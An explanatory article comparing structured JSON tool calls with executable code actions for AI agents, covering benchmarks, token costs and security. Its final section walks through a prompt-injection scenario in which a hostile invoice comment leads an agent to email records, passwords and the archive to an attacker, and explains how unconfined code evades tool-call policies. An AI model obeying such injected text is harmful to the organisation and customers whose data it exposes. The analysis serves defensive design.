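# Code as action or structured tool calls: capability and security in the design of AI agents

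## Two ways an agent can act: structured calls and executable code

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out actions for it, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending an email. The model only produces text, so every agent needs a format in which some of that text counts as an action. Most agents use one of two formats. In a structured tool call, the model names one predefined tool and supplies its arguments, usually in JSON (a plain-text notation for named fields and values). In a code action, the model writes a program, usually in Python, and the software runs it.

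A program can loop over a thousand records, branch on what it finds and pass one tool's output to another without calling the model between steps. It can also do most of what any other program on the same machine can do, unless something confines it. This is still true when an outsider has influenced what the model writes, so the choice of format affects security as well as capability.

### The agent loop

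Both formats fit into the same cycle of observations and actions. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the CodeAct framework, describes the cycle this way. The model receives an observation, which is either a message from the user or a result from the environment, and emits an action. The host carries out the action and returns the outcome to the model as the next observation. The loop ends when the model emits an ordinary answer or the agent reaches a limit. In smolagents, an open-source Python library from the AI company Hugging Face, the default limit is 20 steps, according to Hugging Face's *Agents*.

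The host is the software and machine that run the agent, execute its actions and hold its files and credentials. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract under which the model "never runs anything on its own". The model requests an action and the developer's code executes it, except for a few built-in tools, such as web search, that run on Anthropic's servers. After each action, the host sends the model the whole conversation again, with the new result at the end. Each pass through the model is called a turn, and designers count turns because they take time and money.

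### A structured tool call, step by step

The developer first declares each tool with a name, a plain-language description and a schema that lists the arguments and their types. For a tool called send_email, the schema might require three strings (to, subject and body) and forbid any other field. The host sends these declarations to the model along with the user's request. They take up room in the model's input, and OpenAI's *Function calling* notes that they are billable and suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn.

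The model then generates the call. Varda and Pai, in *Code Mode*, explain that developers train models to output a special token, one with no textual equivalent, to mark the start of a tool call, and another to mark its end. Between the two markers the model writes something like this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "accounts@northfield.example",
    "subject": "Invoice 1042 is overdue",
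    "body": "Invoice 1042 is 41 days late. Please arrange payment."
  }
}
```

When the model generates the end marker, the software running it pauses generation, parses the JSON and passes the request to the agent's host. The request should match the schema, and OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes the model's calls match reliably. Without strict mode, a call may not match, so a careful host checks it against the schema.

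The host then dispatches the call by looking up the name and running the function behind it. One of OpenAI's sample handlers has branches for get_weather and send_email and an error for every other name, so a request for delete_customer would fail without running any function. The host labels the result with the call's identifier and returns it to the model, which continues from there.

Schema validation checks only that the "to" field holds a string, so it accepts any address, including the wrong customer's.

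### A code action, step by step

With code actions, the host gives the model a list of available functions, and the model writes a program that uses them. The host extracts the program from the model's output and passes it to an interpreter, software that executes the code. Whatever the program prints becomes the next observation. Tool results that the program uses but does not print never reach the model.

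If the program fails, the observation is an error message. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* gives the example of a NameError, which Python raises when a program uses a variable it never defined. The model receives the message with a non-zero return code and can write a corrected program on the next turn. Wang and colleagues list this as an advantage of code because most software already produces readable errors, while the designer of a JSON interface has to create such feedback by hand.

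Hosts differ in what they keep between turns. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an Apple benchmark for agents that work from images, uses a persistent interpreter, so a variable set in one action is still there in the next. OpenAI starts a fresh runtime for every program.

Much of what an agent can do with code actions comes from software that nobody declared as a tool. The agent that Wang and colleagues trained used existing Python packages to download and process a table, fit a regression model and draw charts, although no one had written tools for these steps. Ma and colleagues, who support both interfaces, write that structured calls are easy to parse and audit and tolerate malformed output well, but become cumbersome when a task needs complex control flow. They say that code handles loops and conditions naturally but gives up much of the structure.

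### One task in both forms

Suppose a company gives an agent two tools. The first, list_invoices, returns every unpaid invoice with its number, due date and the customer's email address. The second is send_email. A user asks the agent to remind every customer whose invoice is over 30 days late. Of the 200 unpaid invoices, 12 are that late, each owed by a different customer.

With structured calls, the model requests list_invoices in its first turn and receives all 200 records. In its second turn, it identifies the 12 late invoices and makes 12 send_email requests. In its third turn, after receiving the 12 confirmations, it writes the user a summary.

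With a code action, the first turn produces a program:

```python
from datetime import date

sent = 0
for inv in list_invoices():
    due = date.fromisoformat(inv["due_date"])
    days = (date.today() - due).days
    if days > 30:
        send_email(
            to=inv["email"],
            subject=f"Invoice {inv['number']} is overdue",
            body=f"Invoice {inv['number']} is {days} days late. "
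                 "Please arrange payment.",
        )
        sent += 1
print(f"Sent {sent} reminders")
```

The host runs it, the model receives one line of output, and the second turn is the report to the user.

| Form of action | Model turns | Tool calls | Invoice records the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured, one call per turn | 14 | 13 | 200 |
| Structured, parallel calls | 3 | 13 | 200 |
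| Code action | 2 | 13 | 0 |
| Code action, after a first program that prints one record | 3 | 13 or 14 | 1 |

The 14-turn version reflects the state of structured calls in 2024, when Wang and colleagues wrote that an agent using JSON or text has to take a separate action for every input. That description is now out of date. OpenAI advises developers to assume that a response contains several calls, and Anthropic's interface also allows more than one. Vendors still sometimes assume one call per response when they make the comparison. For example, Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* compares a single script that checks the expenses of 20 employees with 20 separate round trips, but the model would need that many only if it looked up one employee at a time.

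Even with parallel calls, structured calls differ from code in two ways. First, the model still has to read all 200 records, do the date arithmetic itself and write out each email, so its work grows with the number of invoices, while the program would be the same length for 12 late customers or 1,200. Second, calls in the same turn can't use each other's results. If each reminder had to include the name of the customer's account manager, supplied by a third tool, the structured version would need another turn, while the program would need only another line.

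Some of the gap comes from how the tools are built. If list_invoices had an argument for the minimum number of days late, the model would read only 12 records. The program works only if the model uses the correct field name, due_date. If the documentation leaves out the format of the results, the agent has to print a record first, and both designs then take three turns. A model that writes each email itself can also detect that one customer has already disputed the bill, while the program above sends that customer the same text as everyone else.

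### From robot programs to programmatic tool calling

The code design grew out of work on robots. Wang and colleagues cite several systems from 2022 and 2023 in which a language model wrote programs to control a robot or a game character. By their account, those systems depended on predefined control commands and hand-engineered prompts, and they struggled to adjust when the environment returned something unexpected. Meanwhile, researchers working on program-aided reasoning used code for a narrower purpose. Their models turned word problems into short programs, and an interpreter computed the answers.

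In 2024, CodeAct put the program inside the agent loop, so the result of each program could shape the next. Wang and colleagues tested 17 models and found that most completed more multi-step tasks with code than with JSON or text. The smolagents library brought the design to a wider public. noze's *SmolAgents* dates its release to 31 December 2024. It offers a CodeAgent, which writes Python and is the default, and a ToolCallingAgent, which writes JSON. The CodeAgent's programs run locally in a restricted interpreter unless the developer chooses otherwise.

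Large providers took up the idea the following year. On 26 September 2025, the network company Cloudflare published Varda and Pai's post on Code Mode, which works with tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to agents. Code Mode converts the tools' declarations into a programming interface in TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, and the model writes a program that uses this interface. Varda and Pai argue that models write such programs better than they make tool calls because they have seen code from millions of real projects but only a small, contrived set of tool calls. Cloudflare's *Codemode*, the documentation for the resulting package, credits CodeAct as the inspiration.

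Anthropic's version followed within two months, and Navid's guide to it, *Programmatic tool calling (PTC)* (2025), is dated 24 November. OpenAI now also has a version, in JavaScript, which Vaughan associates with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in *Programmatic Tool Calling* (2026).

Programmatic tool calling is the form of code action in which the program calls the agent's tools as ordinary functions. In Anthropic's implementation, the company runs the program in a container. When the program calls a tool such as query_database, it pauses, and the developer's host receives a structured request for that tool, tagged to show that a program made it. The host runs the tool and returns the result to the program without showing it to the model. This design therefore still uses structured calls, but the program makes them instead of the model. In the invoice task, the model would take only two turns, but the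 host would still receive 13 separate requests and could inspect the name and arguments in each.

OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends using programs for stages in which code can filter or combine results, and having the model make direct calls by default for actions that change something or need approval. An agent that followed this advice would use a program to find the 12 late invoices and then request the 12 emails directly, taking three turns in total.

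### A program inside a JSON call

These products also blur the line between the two formats, because the program usually travels inside a tool call. The host declares a single tool with a name like execute_python, and the model fills in its one argument:

```json
{
  "name": "execute_python",
  "arguments": {
    "code": "for inv in list_invoices():\n    ..."
  }
}
```

The pattern is common. Anthropic's code execution tool has such a "code" field. Ma and colleagues added an execute_code tool to their structured interface so that agents using it could still write loops. InfoQ (2026) describes a Cloudflare server that exposes only two tools, one to search and one to execute. OpenAI's documentation includes a sample tool, code_exec, described only as "Executes arbitrary Python code". It takes free text, so the program isn't even wrapped in JSON. Tools that run shell commands also fit the pattern,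 since their argument is a small program for the operating system.

For security purposes, a JSON call that carries a program is a code action, because the JSON wrapper does not restrict what the program does. Validation checks that the code field holds a string, and dispatch checks that a tool called execute_python exists. A program that sends 12 reminders and a program that deletes the invoice archive both pass. An agent's log may therefore show only well-formed calls to one approved tool while the host runs programs that nobody foresaw. Ma and colleagues praise structured calls as auditable, but they still hold that generated code needs protection "regardless of how the code is invoked".

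### Sandboxes and prompt injection

Any limit on the program has to come from the environment where it runs. A sandbox is an environment meant to keep code from affecting anything outside it. A language runtime, an operating system or a virtual machine enforces that isolation. OpenAI runs each generated program in a new, isolated instance of V8, a JavaScript engine, with no direct network access, no general-purpose file system and no means of starting other processes. The program can reach external systems only through the tools the developer has enabled. In such a sandbox, a JavaScript version of the invoice program would work as before if the developer had enabled both tools, but it could not read the host's files. It could still email the wrong people, because the sandbox limits which tools the program can reach but doesn't check whether it uses them well.

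Prompt injection is text in the data a model reads, such as a web page or an email, that leads the model to follow an attacker's instructions. The agent loop makes this possible because it returns every observation to the model as more text. Varda and Pai point out that a model reads a tool result just as it reads the user's input, apart from the special tokens that mark where the result begins and ends. Those tokens identify where the text came from, but they do not prevent the model from following instructions in it.

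Both designs are exposed to prompt injection. If each invoice record had a comment field that customers could fill in, the model in the structured version would read 200 comments from outsiders before it sent any emails. In the code version it would read none unless the program printed them, which makes that version safer in this respect. But if an injected instruction does reach the model, the code version is more dangerous, because the attacker can have the agent write and run a program rather than only choose between two tools and set their arguments.

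## What code actions gain in accuracy, steps and tokens

Since 2024, researchers have compared code actions with structured calls several times, with conflicting results. Code wins by 20 percentage points in one test, ties in another and loses in a third. People have proposed at least five advantages of code, and much of the conflict arises because the tests differ in which of these they left in place.

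### Five proposed causes

The most obvious cause is control flow, the loops and conditions a program can contain. Wang and colleagues point out that designers would have to invent special tools to get the same from JSON, such as one that imitates an if-statement.

Programs can also store one tool's output in a variable and pass it to the next tool unchanged, while a model making structured calls has to copy the value out itself. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, a November 2025 post, gives the example of an agent that fetches the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting and attaches it to a customer's record. With structured calls, the transcript passes through the model twice, once as a result and once as an argument. That can add 50,000 tokens (the small units of text by which providers bill), and the model can make mistakes when copying such a long text.

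The other three candidates are familiar from the previous section: existing libraries, readable error messages, and models' familiarity with code from their training.

Only familiarity has been tested more or less in isolation. The other factors usually occur together, and none of the studies below removes loops while keeping variables.

### CodeAct: two experiments on 17 models

Wang and colleagues designed their first experiment to isolate the effect of a model's familiarity with each format. They used problems from API-Bank, an existing tool-use benchmark, and asked each model for exactly one call, written as a Python function call, a JSON object or a line of text in a fixed format. Loops and variables give code no advantage when there is only one call. Code scored best for only 8 of the 17 models. Many open models of the time were bad at JSON. Llama-2-13b, for instance, got 8.5% of calls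 right in JSON, 38.1% in code and 37.3% in plain text.

The closed models were much better at JSON, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the models' developers had trained them for it. Such training is now common, so the familiarity argument is probably somewhat weaker than it was in 2024.

For the second experiment they built a new benchmark, M3ToolEval, with 82 tasks in web browsing, finance, travel planning, science and information processing. Each task typically needs several calls to several tools. The model had ten turns, no worked examples in its prompt, and had to give an answer that matched the correct one exactly. In the code condition it could write full Python programs. OpenAI's gpt-4-1106-preview, the strongest model in this second test, took part in both experiments:

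| gpt-4-1106-preview | Code | JSON | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single calls correct (API-Bank) | 76.7% | 82.7% | 73.4% |
| Multi-tool tasks solved (M3ToolEval) | 74.4% | 52.4% | 53.7% |
| Average turns per multi-tool task | 5.5 | 7.6 | 7.7 |

The same model did 6 points worse with code than with JSON when it had one call to make, and 22 points better when it had many. The gain more likely comes from what a program can do across several calls than from the model's familiarity with code.

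Other models gained less. Wang and colleagues count code as the best format on M3ToolEval for 12 of the 17 models, but two of those scored the same in all three formats, one of them zero. Six of the eight open models solved under 6% of the tasks in every format, so their results are weak evidence for or against code. Code came first for seven of the nine closed models. The clearest exception was Anthropic's claude-instant-1, which solved 31.7% of the tasks with JSON and 20.7% with code. Averaged over all 17 models, the success rate was about 22% with code, 17% with JSON and 14% with text.

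An agent limited to ten turns and one structured call per turn can't finish a task that needs a dozen calls. Current interfaces allow parallel calls, which is a reason to expect a smaller gap between code actions and structured calls today.

### Where "30% fewer steps" comes from

Hugging Face promotes smolagents by saying that code agents need 30% fewer steps. The figure comes from tests on M3ToolEval, where Wang and colleagues reported that code required "up to 30% fewer actions". The largest reduction in their results was 29%, for gpt-4-1106-preview, which averaged 7.7 turns with text and 5.5 with code. Across all 17 models, the average fell only from about 9.2 turns with JSON to 8.7 with code, a little over 5%.

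Both figures need some care. A run ended when the model gave a correct answer or used up its ten turns, so solving more tasks automatically lowered a model's average number of turns. Weak models failed nearly every task and averaged close to ten turns in every format, which hides any saving they might have made. The 30% figure fairly describes the best model of late 2023 on one set of 82 tasks. It measures turns and doesn't translate directly into tokens or money, since a turn that produces a program can be longer than one that produces a single JSON call.

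### A wider test on newer models

Patel, Sen and colleagues repeated the comparison in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (August 2026), using 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models released between November 2024 and July 2026. They tested the models on 309 entries from BFCL v4, a standard benchmark that checks whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. In the JSON condition, the model received the tools in the usual way. In the code condition, it received a Python file with one function per tool and wrote a single script that called them.

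The functions were stubs that only returned the arguments they received. A scoring program compared these arguments with the correct calls. The test ended when the script finished.

Patel and colleagues also ran three smaller tests, on chains of dependent calls, large numbers of independent calls, and prompts containing many irrelevant tools. They publish only each model's score for these tests, and the means below are simple averages of those scores.

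| Test | Entries | JSON, mean of 14 models | Code, mean of 14 models | Models for which code was better / tied / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main BFCL v4 subset | 309 | 78.6% | 77.0% | 10 / 1 / 3 |
| Chains of 2 to 20 calls | 52 | 87.9% | 85.3% | 6 / 1 / 7 |
| Fan-out of 7 to 48 calls | 32 | 96.0% | 98.2% | 3 / 10 / 1 |
| Only the relevant tools in the prompt | 31 | 83.6% | 72.6% | 3 / 1 / 10 |
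| 128 tools in the prompt | 31 | 81.3% | 78.1% | 4 / 2 / 8 |

Patel and colleagues correctly highlight that code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14 models, but the mean for code is lower because three OpenAI models did much worse with it: GPT-4o lost 27 points, GPT-5.4-mini 24 and GPT-4.1 20. They report that these models often wrote the two characters "\n" where the script needed a real line break, and Python rejected the result. Without those three models, code leads JSON by 82.3% to 78.0%. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra gained the most from code, at 10.6 points each.

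An ordinary agent loop would return these syntax errors to the model, which could then fix the script on its next turn. Patel and colleagues instead ended the test at the error and scored the entry zero. This in effect removed error messages as feedback, one of the five advantages claimed for code. A real agent built on GPT-4o might therefore lose less than 27 points, though fixing the errors would take extra turns.

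They conclude that success with code depends on a model's generation, but the release dates don't fit this very well. GPT-5.4-mini, which failed, came out in March 2026, seven months after GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, which did better with code than with JSON. The newest models handle code well, but a developer can't assume that a recent model will.

#### Chains of dependent calls

In chains, where each call needs the result of the one before, six models did better with code and seven did worse, although this is where code should help most. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 80.8% to 96.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 from 80.8% to 94.2%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.5% to 73.1%. GPT-4.1 fell from 98.1% to 40.4%, which Patel and colleagues again attribute to line breaks.

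These results contradict the paper's claim that all five Anthropic models and the three GPT-5.6 models do at least as well with code as with JSON in all three smaller tests. On chains alone, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra did worse with code.

Patel and colleagues also report that code's advantage grows with chain length, reaching 18.8 points at 12 or more calls. This trend is expected, but the evidence for it is limited, since only 17 of the 52 chains had six or more calls and only ten had 13 or more.

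A deeper problem is that the chained tasks don't test the passing of real data from one tool to the next, which is the main reason to expect code to do well on chains. In one task, the model must find the circumference of a circle with radius 7, and then the perimeter of a square whose side is that circumference. A normal program would store the first tool's answer and pass it to the second, but the stub only returns the number 7. So in the script that Patel and colleagues print, the model works out 2 × π × 7 itself and gives the second tool that number. This succeeds because the model can calculate the circumference without the tool. It would fail with a tool that looks up a customer's address, since no model can work out the address in advance. The test therefore measures only whether a model can write several correct calls in one script.

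The same reservation applies to speed. Patel and colleagues found that code finished chains in about half the time of JSON for 13 of the 14 models, with individual ratios between 0.32 and 0.96. Part of that saving would survive with real tools, since a script needs fewer passes through the model. (GPT-5 was the exception. It took 2.8 times as long with code because it reasoned at such length first.)

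#### Many independent calls

Fan-out means making many calls that don't depend on each other, such as looking up the population of 48 countries. Patel and colleagues count 13 models that did at least as well on these tasks with code as with JSON calls, but ten of these scored 100% with both. GPT-5 gained the most from code, rising from 71.9% to 96.9%, because with JSON it began to leave out calls once a task needed more than 13 calls.

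To find where a stronger model fails, Patel and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 longer lists. With JSON, it made every call when the task required up to 70. Its accuracy fell to 75% at 72 calls and to zero at 100. With code, its accuracy was still 100% at 100 calls, presumably because a loop over 100 items is no longer than a loop over ten. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote 100 JSON calls without an error, so the limit applies only to some models. Patel and colleagues acknowledge this, although elsewhere they call it a hard structural limit of JSON calling.

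Token use followed a similar pattern. Below about 26 calls, code used more tokens than JSON because its prompt has to include instructions for writing scripts. At 30 calls, code used 3,380 tokens and JSON used 3,559. At 48 calls, code used 3,535, which was 31% fewer than JSON's 5,097. On chains, code used 1.5 times as many input tokens as JSON. The stubs return almost nothing, so these counts leave out the largest saving that vendors advertise, which comes from keeping large results out of the model's context.

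#### Crowded prompts

An agent connected to many services may have hundreds of tool descriptions in its prompt. Patel and colleagues added irrelevant ones until there were 128, and report that JSON lost 2.3 points on average while code gained 5.5. JSON still scored higher with 128 tools, at 81.3% against 78.1%, although they present the result as a sign that code is robust. Code improved because it had started from only 72.6%, and the largest gains came from GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-4o, two of the models with the line-break problem. Each of the 31 entries is worth about 3 points, so these results seem to give no clear reason to prefer either format when the prompt is crowded.

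### Coding agents and assistants that use images

The tests so far compare the formats in isolation. Agents in working products usually have both, so the practical question is what happens when a developer removes one.

Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, did this with two commercial coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. Each agent worked in three set-ups: with its normal tools, with a shell and tools for reading files but none for editing them, and with a single tool called execute_code that runs Python and shell commands. The tasks were 93 computations, such as data processing, and 100 repairs to real software from the benchmark SWE-bench. They ran every combination three times.

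Pass rates differed by under 3 points between execute_code alone and the cheaper of the two other set-ups, for both agents on both kinds of task, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The results show that these agents could do without their structured tools for searching and editing files, and that keeping those tools did no harm. They don't show that code and JSON are equally good, because all three set-ups could already run code.

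The restriction to execute_code did affect cost. On computations, it cut the cost by 24.6% with Claude Code and by 6.7% with Codex, though the Codex saving is within the noise. On software repairs, it cut the cost by 19.9% with Codex but raised it by 14.4% with Claude Code, though that increase could also be chance.

Yang and colleagues found that without its editing tool, Claude Code had to write a Python script for every change to a file, and its output grew by 40%. Most of the extra cost came from tasks that at least one set-up failed. On repairs that all three set-ups completed, the difference shrank to 4.1%. Codex made as many passes through the model as before, about 18 per task, but it made fewer tool calls and its scripts printed less. With execute_code, the minimum length of the longest 1% of its tool outputs fell from about 40,000 characters to about 17,000. Codex thus saved money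 chiefly by filtering text before the model read it. However, Codex has no switch for turning off its editing tool, so Yang and colleagues had to tell the model not to use it, and it almost always complied.

MM-ToolSandBox (Ma et al., Apple) compares the two interfaces more directly, on 258 scenarios in which an agent reads photos, charts or screenshots and then acts in simulated phone apps. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's success rate was 7.7 points higher with code than with structured calls, and that of the open model Qwen 3.5-397B was 6.6 points higher. The difference for GPT-5.4 was 1.2 points, while Kimi 2.6 did better with structured calls. Repeated runs varied by less than 1.3 points, so the gains for Claude and Qwen are probably real, but the one for GPT-5.4 may not be. The paper concludes that neither interface is better overall.

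Two features of this benchmark limit how large the gap could be. Its structured interface included an execute_code tool, so agents could use loops in both modes. Also, about half of the strongest models' failures came from misreading an image, which no action format can fix.

### Token savings: measurements and examples

Vendors have reported savings of 20% to 99.9%. The highest figures are the most widely quoted, but none of them was measured on agents performing tasks.

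The 98.7% figure comes from the sales meeting example, for which Anthropic gives 150,000 tokens with structured calls and 2,000 with code. These are round numbers for a single imagined task. Much of the saving comes from storing the tool descriptions as files and letting the agent open only those it needs. Patel and colleagues included a set-up of this kind in their test of crowded prompts, and the 14 models averaged only 22% accuracy with 128 tools. Anthropic's version may well work better, but its post gives no accuracy figure.

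The 99.9% figure comes from Cloudflare. Carey (2026), in *Code Mode: give agents an entire API in 1,000 tokens*, describes the two-tool server from the previous section, which gives agents access to more than 2,500 of the company's operations. The descriptions of the two tools take up about 1,000 tokens, while describing every operation as its own tool would take 1.17 million. Carey counted only the descriptions and ran no tasks for this comparison, so it leaves out the tokens an agent spends on searching and reading results. The baseline is also extreme. By Carey's own account, 1.17 million tokens is more than the most advanced models could accept, so nobody would have built an agent that way. Glama's directory entry for the same server, *Cloudflare MCP Server*, mentions a version with minimal descriptions that needs about 244,000 tokens.

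Developers can also save most of the tokens used for tool descriptions without using code. *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, which Anthropic posted later in November 2025, describes a search tool that finds and loads structured tools as the model needs them. In its example, the tokens used before any work begins fall from about 77,000 to 8,700. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, the search tool also raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. The agent still makes ordinary structured calls, so a comparison that attributes this whole saving to code overstates the benefit of code.

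The savings that belong to code itself come from results that the model doesn't have to read and turns it doesn't have to take. Anthropic has measured these on several workloads:

| Published figure | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 98.7% fewer tokens | Anthropic | One imagined task |
| 99.9% fewer input tokens | Carey | Count of tool descriptions |
| 37% fewer tokens (43,588 to 27,297) | Anthropic | Measured average on complex research tasks |
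| 38% fewer billed input tokens | Anthropic | Measured on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools |
| 24% fewer input tokens | Anthropic | Measured average on web-research benchmarks |
| 20 to 40% fewer tokens | Anthropic | Typical customer requests with 10 to 49 tools |
| 8% higher cost | Anthropic | Measured on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark |

It is therefore reasonable to expect savings of 20% to 40% on a workload that suits code. However, these figures come from Anthropic, which was reporting on its own product and has published few details about how it obtained them.

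Accuracy rose much less than the headline savings might suggest, and it didn't change on the project-management benchmark. Anthropic's November post reports an increase from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of knowledge retrieval. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* reports that web research improved by an average of 11%.

In the expense check on 20 employees from the previous section, which comes from the same November post, code reduces what the model reads from 200 KB to 1 KB. Nothing in the post suggests that Anthropic measured this reduction, though readers could take it for a result. A few paragraphs earlier, Anthropic gives the size of the same data as "50 KB+".

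### Which tasks gain

Long tool outputs are the best-supported reason to use code. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 1,298 questions about real responses from services such as hotel booking and company filings. The average response length ranged from 24,000 to 74,000 characters, depending on the service. The model either read the response and answered directly, or wrote Python code to extract the answer.

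When a question required filtering the records or calculating something from them, all 15 models were more accurate with code. When it only required reading out one value, 10 of the 15 did better answering directly. For example, switching GPT-4o from direct answers to code corrected 40% of its answers to calculation questions and turned 2% from right to wrong. On questions about a single value, the switch corrected 1% and turned 14% from right to wrong.

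Gaining accuracy and saving tokens can conflict. Programmatic tool calling saves tokens by keeping the response away from the model, but in these tests code worked best when the model could see the full response while writing the program. A formal description of the fields didn't fully replace the response, because a description may not show, for example, that every price is text beginning with "USD". Kate and colleagues found that a shortened response was better than none, which supports printing one record before writing the full program.

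Code actions also suit tasks with high fan-out. They save tokens once a task needs enough calls, and Patel and colleagues put the break-even point at about 26. With real tools, it should come earlier when the results are large. A model that has to write out a very long list of structured calls may also start dropping some. For a handful of calls with short answers, parallel structured calls work as well as code.

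The benefit of code is harder to judge for long chains of calls, because a program saves turns only if it can continue without returning to the model for the next decision. It can convert a price, check it against a limit and then place an order, since the rule is known in advance. But if the next call depends on the content of a customer's complaint, the model has to process the complaint before choosing that call. Consistent with this, Anthropic found that programmatic tool calling left scores unchanged on τ²-bench, where each turn involves one or two calls in sequence, while adding the 8% to the cost. Anthropic lists strictly sequential work as a weak fit, along with small numbers of calls that return little data and tools that need the user's response between calls.

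Much of what assistants do every day falls into that last group. An agent that looks up one order, changes one appointment or sends one message has nothing to loop over and little to filter, and the evidence gives no general reason to expect a program to do it better than a structured call. The choice of model can matter as much as the task. On the same benchmark, Claude 4.5 Sonnet did better with code and Kimi 2.6 with structured calls. A developer who can't tell which approach suits an application can follow Anthropic's advice to measure billed tokens both ways on a sample of real requests, and should also check accuracy on that sample.

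## What executable code adds to the attack surface

A developer can measure an agent's token use and accuracy on a sample of ordinary requests, but that sample reveals little about what an attacker could do. That depends on the agent's attack surface, the set of operations and inputs through which an attacker could cause harm. Structured calls and code actions share much of this surface, but code also adds to it.

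### What limits the harm in each design

In a structured call, the model picks a tool t and arguments a. Before running the call, the host can check it against a policy P(t, a), which determines whether to allow it, refuse it or ask a person. For send_email, the policy might require the recipient to be in the customer database. If the call passes, the host runs code that the developer wrote in advance. An attacker who fully controls the model can therefore cause only the set of effects E that the tools produce on calls P allows.

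In a code action, the model writes a program that can do whatever its process is able to do. The program can call the agent's tools and, unless something prevents it, open files, connect to the network and read environment variables (process settings that often include passwords and access keys). Security engineers use the term ambient authority for permissions that code has only because of the process it runs in. Let R be the effects that a program can cause without using a tool. If the host tests P on every tool call the program makes, the attacker's limit is E plus R. If it doesn't, the limit is anything the tools can do with any arguments, plus R.

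Confinement means making R small. If R were empty and the host checked every tool call, a program could have no effect that a series of structured calls couldn't also have, except using up memory and processor time. The security of structured calling therefore depends on the policy and on how safely the developer wrote each tool, while the security of code also depends on confinement.

A good policy can't replace confinement, because an unconfined program can bypass the check or tamper with it. Two recent papers on checking agents' tool calls acknowledge this limit. In *Agenra* (2026), a monitor tests each call before it runs, but the boundary around the monitor depends on the identity of Python objects, "which does not isolate arbitrary Python code". *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a system that grants permissions to coding agents and withdraws them as the task proceeds. Its guarantees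 don't cover sandbox bypasses or tool use outside the path it checks. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends runtime checks that cover the whole execution environment, including network access and the tokens an agent holds for remote services.

### Combining tools is not the new power

Since programs are good at chaining tools, it is tempting to see the chaining itself as the danger. But an agent that makes structured calls can also request list_invoices in one turn and, in the next, email the results to a stranger. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes this problem for ordinary structured calls, noting that agents may combine tools across organisational, data and trust boundaries. A policy that judges each call by itself misses the problem in both formats, because reading invoices and sending email are each legitimate.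 (Defences that track where data came from address this, and a later section covers them.)

Code makes such combinations easier to repeat on a large scale, though an hourly limit on emails would reduce that difference.

The more important change is the loss of a checkpoint between calls. When an agent makes structured calls one at a time, the model reads each result before writing the next call, so it can change course. The host receives each call in full and can check the actual values or show them to a person before running it. With a code action, the model reads nothing until the program ends. The host can still check the values only if each tool call leaves the program's process and passes through the host, as it does in Anthropic's programmatic tool calling. Parallel structured calls also prevent the model from reading results between calls, but the host still has every argument before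 the first call runs.

### Why inspecting the program isn't enough

The host could try to restore the checkpoint by examining the program before running it. Some checks are easy and useful, such as refusing any program that imports a networking library, but no checker can determine what every program will do.

No checker can always tell whether a program will email an outsider. Consider a program that runs a calculation, which sends no email, and then emails an outsider. The program sends the email only if the calculation finishes, so a checker that could always predict the email could also tell whether any given calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that, and in 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

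A time limit on each program removes the infinite case, but a more practical obstacle remains, because the program's behaviour depends on values that don't exist until it runs. Even the harmless reminder program calls send_email with the address stored in each late record. A reviewer can see that call in the program's text, but not the 12 addresses. In the structured version, the host has 12 literal addresses to check. Dunkel (2026), in *DADL*, makes the same point about web requests. Arbitrary code can build a request's address while it runs, from its inputs or from another server's response, so nobody can list its requests in advance. Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, add the case of a payload hidden in a tool's output, which takes effect only when the program decodes it, after the inspection.

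A checker can still be safe if it rejects every program it can't show to be harmless, though it will then reject many harmless programs too. Otherwise, the host has to enforce its limits while the program runs.

### The invoice task with one hostile invoice

Suppose the invoice records have the comment field imagined earlier, and one customer writes a comment telling the agent to collect the company's invoice records and passwords and send them to that customer. Assume also that the model follows any such instructions it reads, the host holds the database password in an environment variable, and the host's process has permission to change the invoice archive on disk. The send_email policy allows only customers as recipients.

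With structured calls, the comment is certain to reach the model. The model can email all 200 records to the attacker, which the policy allows because the attacker is a customer. It can also put false bank details in the 12 reminders. It can't send the password, because no tool returns it, and it can't delete the archive.

The developer could remove most of this risk with a narrower tool. Suppose send_reminder takes only an invoice number, and the host looks up the address and writes the text. An attacker could then trigger or suppress reminders, but could no longer choose who receives them or what they contain.

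With code, the comment stays in a variable, so the attack usually fails. It succeeds only if the text reaches the model some other way. A program that prints one record to learn its format might print the hostile one. Error messages can also carry hostile text. If send_email rejects a malformed address and quotes it in the error, whatever the customer typed into the address field goes back to the model.

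If the text gets through, the attacker can shape the next program. If that program runs with the host's permissions, it can read the password and the archive and send both over its own network connection. Neither the policy on send_email nor the switch to send_reminder prevents this, because the program uses neither tool. If the program runs in a sandbox with no files, network access or credentials, and the host checks each tool call, the attacker can again act only through the tools.

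| | Structured calls | Code with the host's permissions | Code confined to the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile comment reaches the model | Always | Only if printed or quoted in an error | Only if printed or quoted in an error |
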